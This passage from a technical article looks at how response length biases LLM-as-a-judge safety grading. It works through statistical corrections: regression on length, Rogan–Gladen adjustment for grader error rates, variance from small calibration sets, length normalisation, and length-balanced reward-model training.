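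Others soon adopted the idea. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added length and three formatting features to the regression that ranks Arena models. The length feature is the difference in tokens between two answers divided by their total length, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. Length was the dominant style factor. With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for response length, formatting and loading time in its ranking of models by user preference.

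Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that their analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better. Their result also makes the AlpacaEval figures harder to interpret, because a metric that removes the effect of length was validated against votes that partly follow length.

### Adapting the regression to risk labels

A risk label belongs to one response, so there is no baseline answer and no length difference to set to zero. A regression for flagged responses could take the form

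P(flagged) = logistic[αₘ + βg(L) + γₓ],

where αₘ is the model's tendency to produce flagged responses, L is the length of the response, and γₓ allows for the prompt. The function g should be flexible, because risk may peak at middling lengths.

To get an equal-length rate, the evaluator predicts the probability of a flag at each length in the reference mix and averages the predictions. Predicting at the average length gives a different answer. In the two-model example, with short coded as 0 and long as 1, predicting at 0.5 gives 8.2% for both models, while averaging the predictions for the two lengths gives the correct 10%.

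Flags are also much rarer than wins. The terse model has only 32 flags in 500 responses, too few to estimate a flexible length effect for that model alone. Sharing β across models makes the estimate steadier, but it assumes that length affects the verdict equally in every model. A penalty on large coefficients also helps, because a model with no flags would otherwise have an αₘ of minus infinity.

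Refusals can cause the same problem as the truncation attack even when no one is trying to cheat. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests in 20 words each and gives harmful 400-word answers to the other 10%. Its true harmful rate is 10%, but a length effect fitted to this model alone would predict a rate near 0% at 20 words and near 100% at 400 words, and neither matches its true rate. The evaluator should compare refusal rates first, then fit the regression to compliant answers only.

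Even then, β mixes grading errors with real harm that comes with extra detail. Human labels can separate the two. If h is 1 for a response that people judge harmful and 0 for a safe one, the regression becomes

P(flagged) = logistic[a + bh + cg(L) + dhg(L)].

The false positive rate changes with length if c is not zero, and the true positive rate does if c + d is not zero. Only these effects are candidates for correction when the estimand is harm as deployed. Dubois and colleagues tested their method only on AlpacaEval's simple English instructions, so their measured gains can't be assumed to apply to either of these regressions.

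### Correcting for the grader's error rates

The expected ASR is TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a), where a is the true harmful rate. Solving for a gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimating the judges' error rates from a human-labelled calibration set. In the earlier example, the correction would recover the true rate of 10% for both models from their expected ASRs of 10.8% and 18.0%.

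This correction only works if the error rates fit the model being tested. The grader's FPR was 2% on the terse model and 10% on the verbose one. If the evaluator applied the terse model's FPR to the verbose model, the corrected rate would be (18 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 18.2%, no better than the uncorrected 18%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing calibration data across models requires the judge's errors to be the same for each.

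Estimating the rates separately by length needs a weaker assumption, that the grader treats different models alike at a given length. The evaluator corrects each stratum and then averages with the model's own mix of lengths:

a = Σ πₛ(ASRₛ − FPRₛ)/(TPRₛ − FPRₛ),

where πₛ is the share of the model's responses in stratum s. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar extension in which the judge's errors depend on other factors, and they name response length as one.

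In the example with flagged rates of 4% and 16%, suppose that the grader has a TPR of 90% at both lengths and an FPR of 1% on short responses and 11% on long ones. The corrected harmful rates are 3.4% for short responses and 6.3% for long ones. The four possible comparisons are then:

| | Terse model | Verbose model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, own lengths | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| Flagged rate, 50/50 mix | 10.0% | 10.0% |
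| Corrected for errors, own lengths | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| Corrected for errors, 50/50 mix | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The third row estimates harm as deployed. The verbose model is still somewhat more harmful because its long responses really are harmful more often. However, the gap has shrunk from 7.2 points to 1.8. Standardisation alone would have hidden this difference and doubled the apparent harm.

A simpler correction needs no error rates. The evaluator has people label a random sample of one model's responses, calculates how far the grader's flagged rate in the sample is from the human rate, and applies that difference to the full set. This is the basis of prediction-powered inference. It makes no assumption about length, but it needs a new sample for every model because the difference depends on the share of responses that are harmful. If the calibration set is half harmful and the grader has a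 TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the errors cancel and the difference is zero. A model with a true rate of 10% would then keep its uncorrected flagged rate of 18%. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias when they simulated calibration and test sets with different shares of correct answers, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased. Their simulations kept the judge's error rates constant, so they don't cover a change in the mix of lengths.

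The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the ASR. If an attack counts as successful when the grader flags any of ten responses, the evaluator needs the TPR and FPR for whole sets of ten responses.

### Uncertainty from small strata

Human labels add uncertainty of their own. In the formula from Lee and colleagues, written for risk labels, the variance of the corrected rate in one stratum is approximately

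[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here n is the number of graded responses in the stratum, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and harmful responses with human labels. Suppose each stratum has 100 labelled safe responses and 20 labelled harmful ones (240 labels in total). The terse model's corrected rate for long responses is 6.3%, with a 95% interval from 0% to about 18%. The verbose model's overall rate is 5.7%, with an interval from 0% to about 13%. The 1.8-point gap in the table is therefore well within the uncertainty.

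More labels on safe responses would help most, because a is small and the TPR term is multiplied by a². Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget suggests about 5.5 safe labels for every harmful one in the long stratum. Merging adjacent strata also reduces the variance but brings back some of the length bias if error rates differ within the merged group.

The denominator, TPR minus FPR, can also make the corrected score unstable. For a grader with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, the denominator is only 0.2, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by five. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts contain no information about harm and no correction is possible.

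With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it when checking whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For the film dataset MovieLens, the estimate of specificity (1 − FPR) depended on three labels, so it could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three of the four corrected rates were negative. Setting a negative rate to zero doesn't make it accurate. The study's annotation form also showed the human annotators the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels towards it. For a safety calibration set, annotators should label the responses without seeing the grader's verdicts.

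A grader that misses most harm may flag nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that detected roughly a fifth of the faults in conversations with transaction agents, and in one case the judge flagged nothing. If a grader has a TPR of 20% and its errors are independent, it would miss every one of ten harmful responses about 11% of the time.

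Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on win rates for six Chatbot Arena models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to tell most models apart in a safety comparison.

The researchers also asked when correction is better than using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes and can grade unlimited responses, and the labelled sample is large, their condition for preferring correction implies an accuracy of at least 85% when half of the responses are harmful, and about 93% when 10% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition. With a judge that falls short, an evaluator interested in only one model would do better to report the rate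 estimated from the human labels. Correction becomes more attractive when the same labels can be used for many models, provided that the judge's error rates at each length carry over from one model to another.

A bootstrap is a practical way to calculate the interval when each prompt has several responses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, resamples whole papers and draws new values for the judge's error rates 10,000 times, recalculating the corrected rate each time. A safety evaluator could likewise resample whole prompts, so that responses to one prompt stay together. The study had no human-human pairs in its calibration set and describes the transfer of error rates to them as "plausible but untested". Applying the error rates to a new model in a safety evaluation calls for the same caution.

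### Dividing a score by length, or subtracting an average

Dividing scores by length is a simple correction that assumes scores rise in proportion to length. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, a 20-word refusal with a score of 1 would have 5 points per 100 words. A 400-word set of harmful instructions with a score of 5 would have 1.25, so the refusal would appear four times as harmful.

The best evidence of over-correction comes from multiple-choice tests that score each answer by the probability a model assigns to its text. Each token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so longer answers tend to lose, and evaluators often divide the total by length to compensate. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length frequently over-corrects and favours longer answers instead.

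For example, suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.2, and another has four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The short answer has the higher total log-probability (−1.61 versus −2.62), but the long answer has the higher average per token (−0.65 versus −1.61). The long answer's last three tokens are easy to predict once the first is known, so they raise its average without making it a better answer.

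Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, calculates the probability of each answer with an explicit prior over answer length. It had less length bias than either the total or the average across the benchmarks tested. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a milder correction on models that process images, dividing the score by length raised to an adjustable power. Accuracy rose when the right option was shorter and fell when it was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. Oostermeijer instead found over-correction in favour of longer answers, so the direction of the side effect has to be measured.

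This setting differs greatly from risk grading. Likelihood scores depend on length because they are sums over tokens, whereas an LLM judge reads the whole response and writes a verdict. The closest parallel in safety is a streaming detector like the one in *TRACE*, which also combines a value from every token into a cumulative risk. Even there, dividing by length would reduce the contribution of a short dangerous passage.

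A bounded score usually needs a gentler correction than dividing by length. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) scores how clearly each of several elements appears in a piece of reasoning, from 0 to 2. Each doubling of length added a similar amount to the total, so the researchers divided by the logarithm of length. Relative to their median of 368 words, this lowers the score of a 708-word text by 10%, while dividing by length would lower it by 48%. A risk score may not grow with length in either of these ways, since it can jump when a response supplies the last step of a procedure.

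*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates length bias from the data as the average score of responses of similar length, then subtracts it from each response's score. A more robust version uses locally weighted regression. Across 33 reward models, the method raised performance on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better answer higher, by an average of 3.11 points.

Subtraction doesn't assume proportionality, but it requires true quality to be unrelated to length on average, which is often not the case in safety data. If nearly all 20-word responses are refusals that score 1, and nearly all 400-word responses are harmful and score 5, subtraction leaves both groups near zero. An evaluator could avoid this by estimating the curve only from responses that people have judged equally harmful.

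### Asking the grader for a harmful passage

A rubric can require the grader to quote the passage that makes a response harmful and to explain what a reader could do with it. If the grader can't find such a passage, it has to label the response safe. Software can check that the quotation appears word for word in the response. Another grader can then judge the quotation without seeing how long the response was.

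Suppose the first grader catches 90% of long harmful responses and wrongly flags 11% of long safe ones. If the second confirms 95% of the correct quotations and 20% of the mistaken ones, the overall TPR is 85.5% and the FPR is 2.2%. The second step removes most of the false alarms but adds a few misses. But the first grader still searches the whole response, so a longer text gives it more passages to quote by mistake.

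Quoting a passage also removes its context. A safe explanation of how to recognise a phishing email may include a sample email that looks harmful on its own. In other responses, the harm may come from several passages that each look harmless on their own. The second grader should therefore see the request and, where necessary, several quotations. The figures in this example are hypothetical, so an evaluator should run the padding test with the old and new rubrics on the same responses before relying on the change.

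### Training graders on length-balanced data

Developers who train their own grader can try to weaken the link between length and labels in its training data. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", is an early example. The original data contained about 700,000 pairs of answers, and the preferred answer was longer in around 60% of them.

For each prompt, the researchers added four answers borrowed from two other prompts to the prompt's own two. These six answers form 15 pairs, 14 of them new. The researchers labeled an answer to the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as tied. A borrowed answer loses to a relevant one however long it is, so length predicts the winner less well. After filtering out many easy pairs, they trained on 2.4 million examples. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

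| Part of RewardBench | Original data (%) | Augmented data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

A language model trained with the new reward model also wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

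The 5.4-point gain on Safety is encouraging, but it doesn't measure length bias in safety grading. The new pairs also weaken other shortcuts, such as formatting and stock openings, and more than triple the size of the training set. The Safety score doesn't show whether accuracy improved on short harmful answers or long safe ones.

The labelling rule is also risky for a safety grader because it treats even the rejected answer to a prompt as acceptable. If the prompt asks for a dangerous procedure and the rejected answer supplies it, training on these labels teaches the grader to prefer that answer to a harmless answer about something else. A guard model needs new examples with their own risk labels, especially long safe answers and short harmful ones.

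More recent work has changed the training target instead of the data. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a translation grader on errors per unit of length. They present this as a way to find the cause of the bias and keep human error ratings as the standard of quality. A guard model trained in the same way would still need a separate score for the worst passage.

Balancing can also remove information that the grader was using correctly. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data, their reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. After retraining, a developer should therefore check the TPR and FPR at each length on data from a source not used in training.
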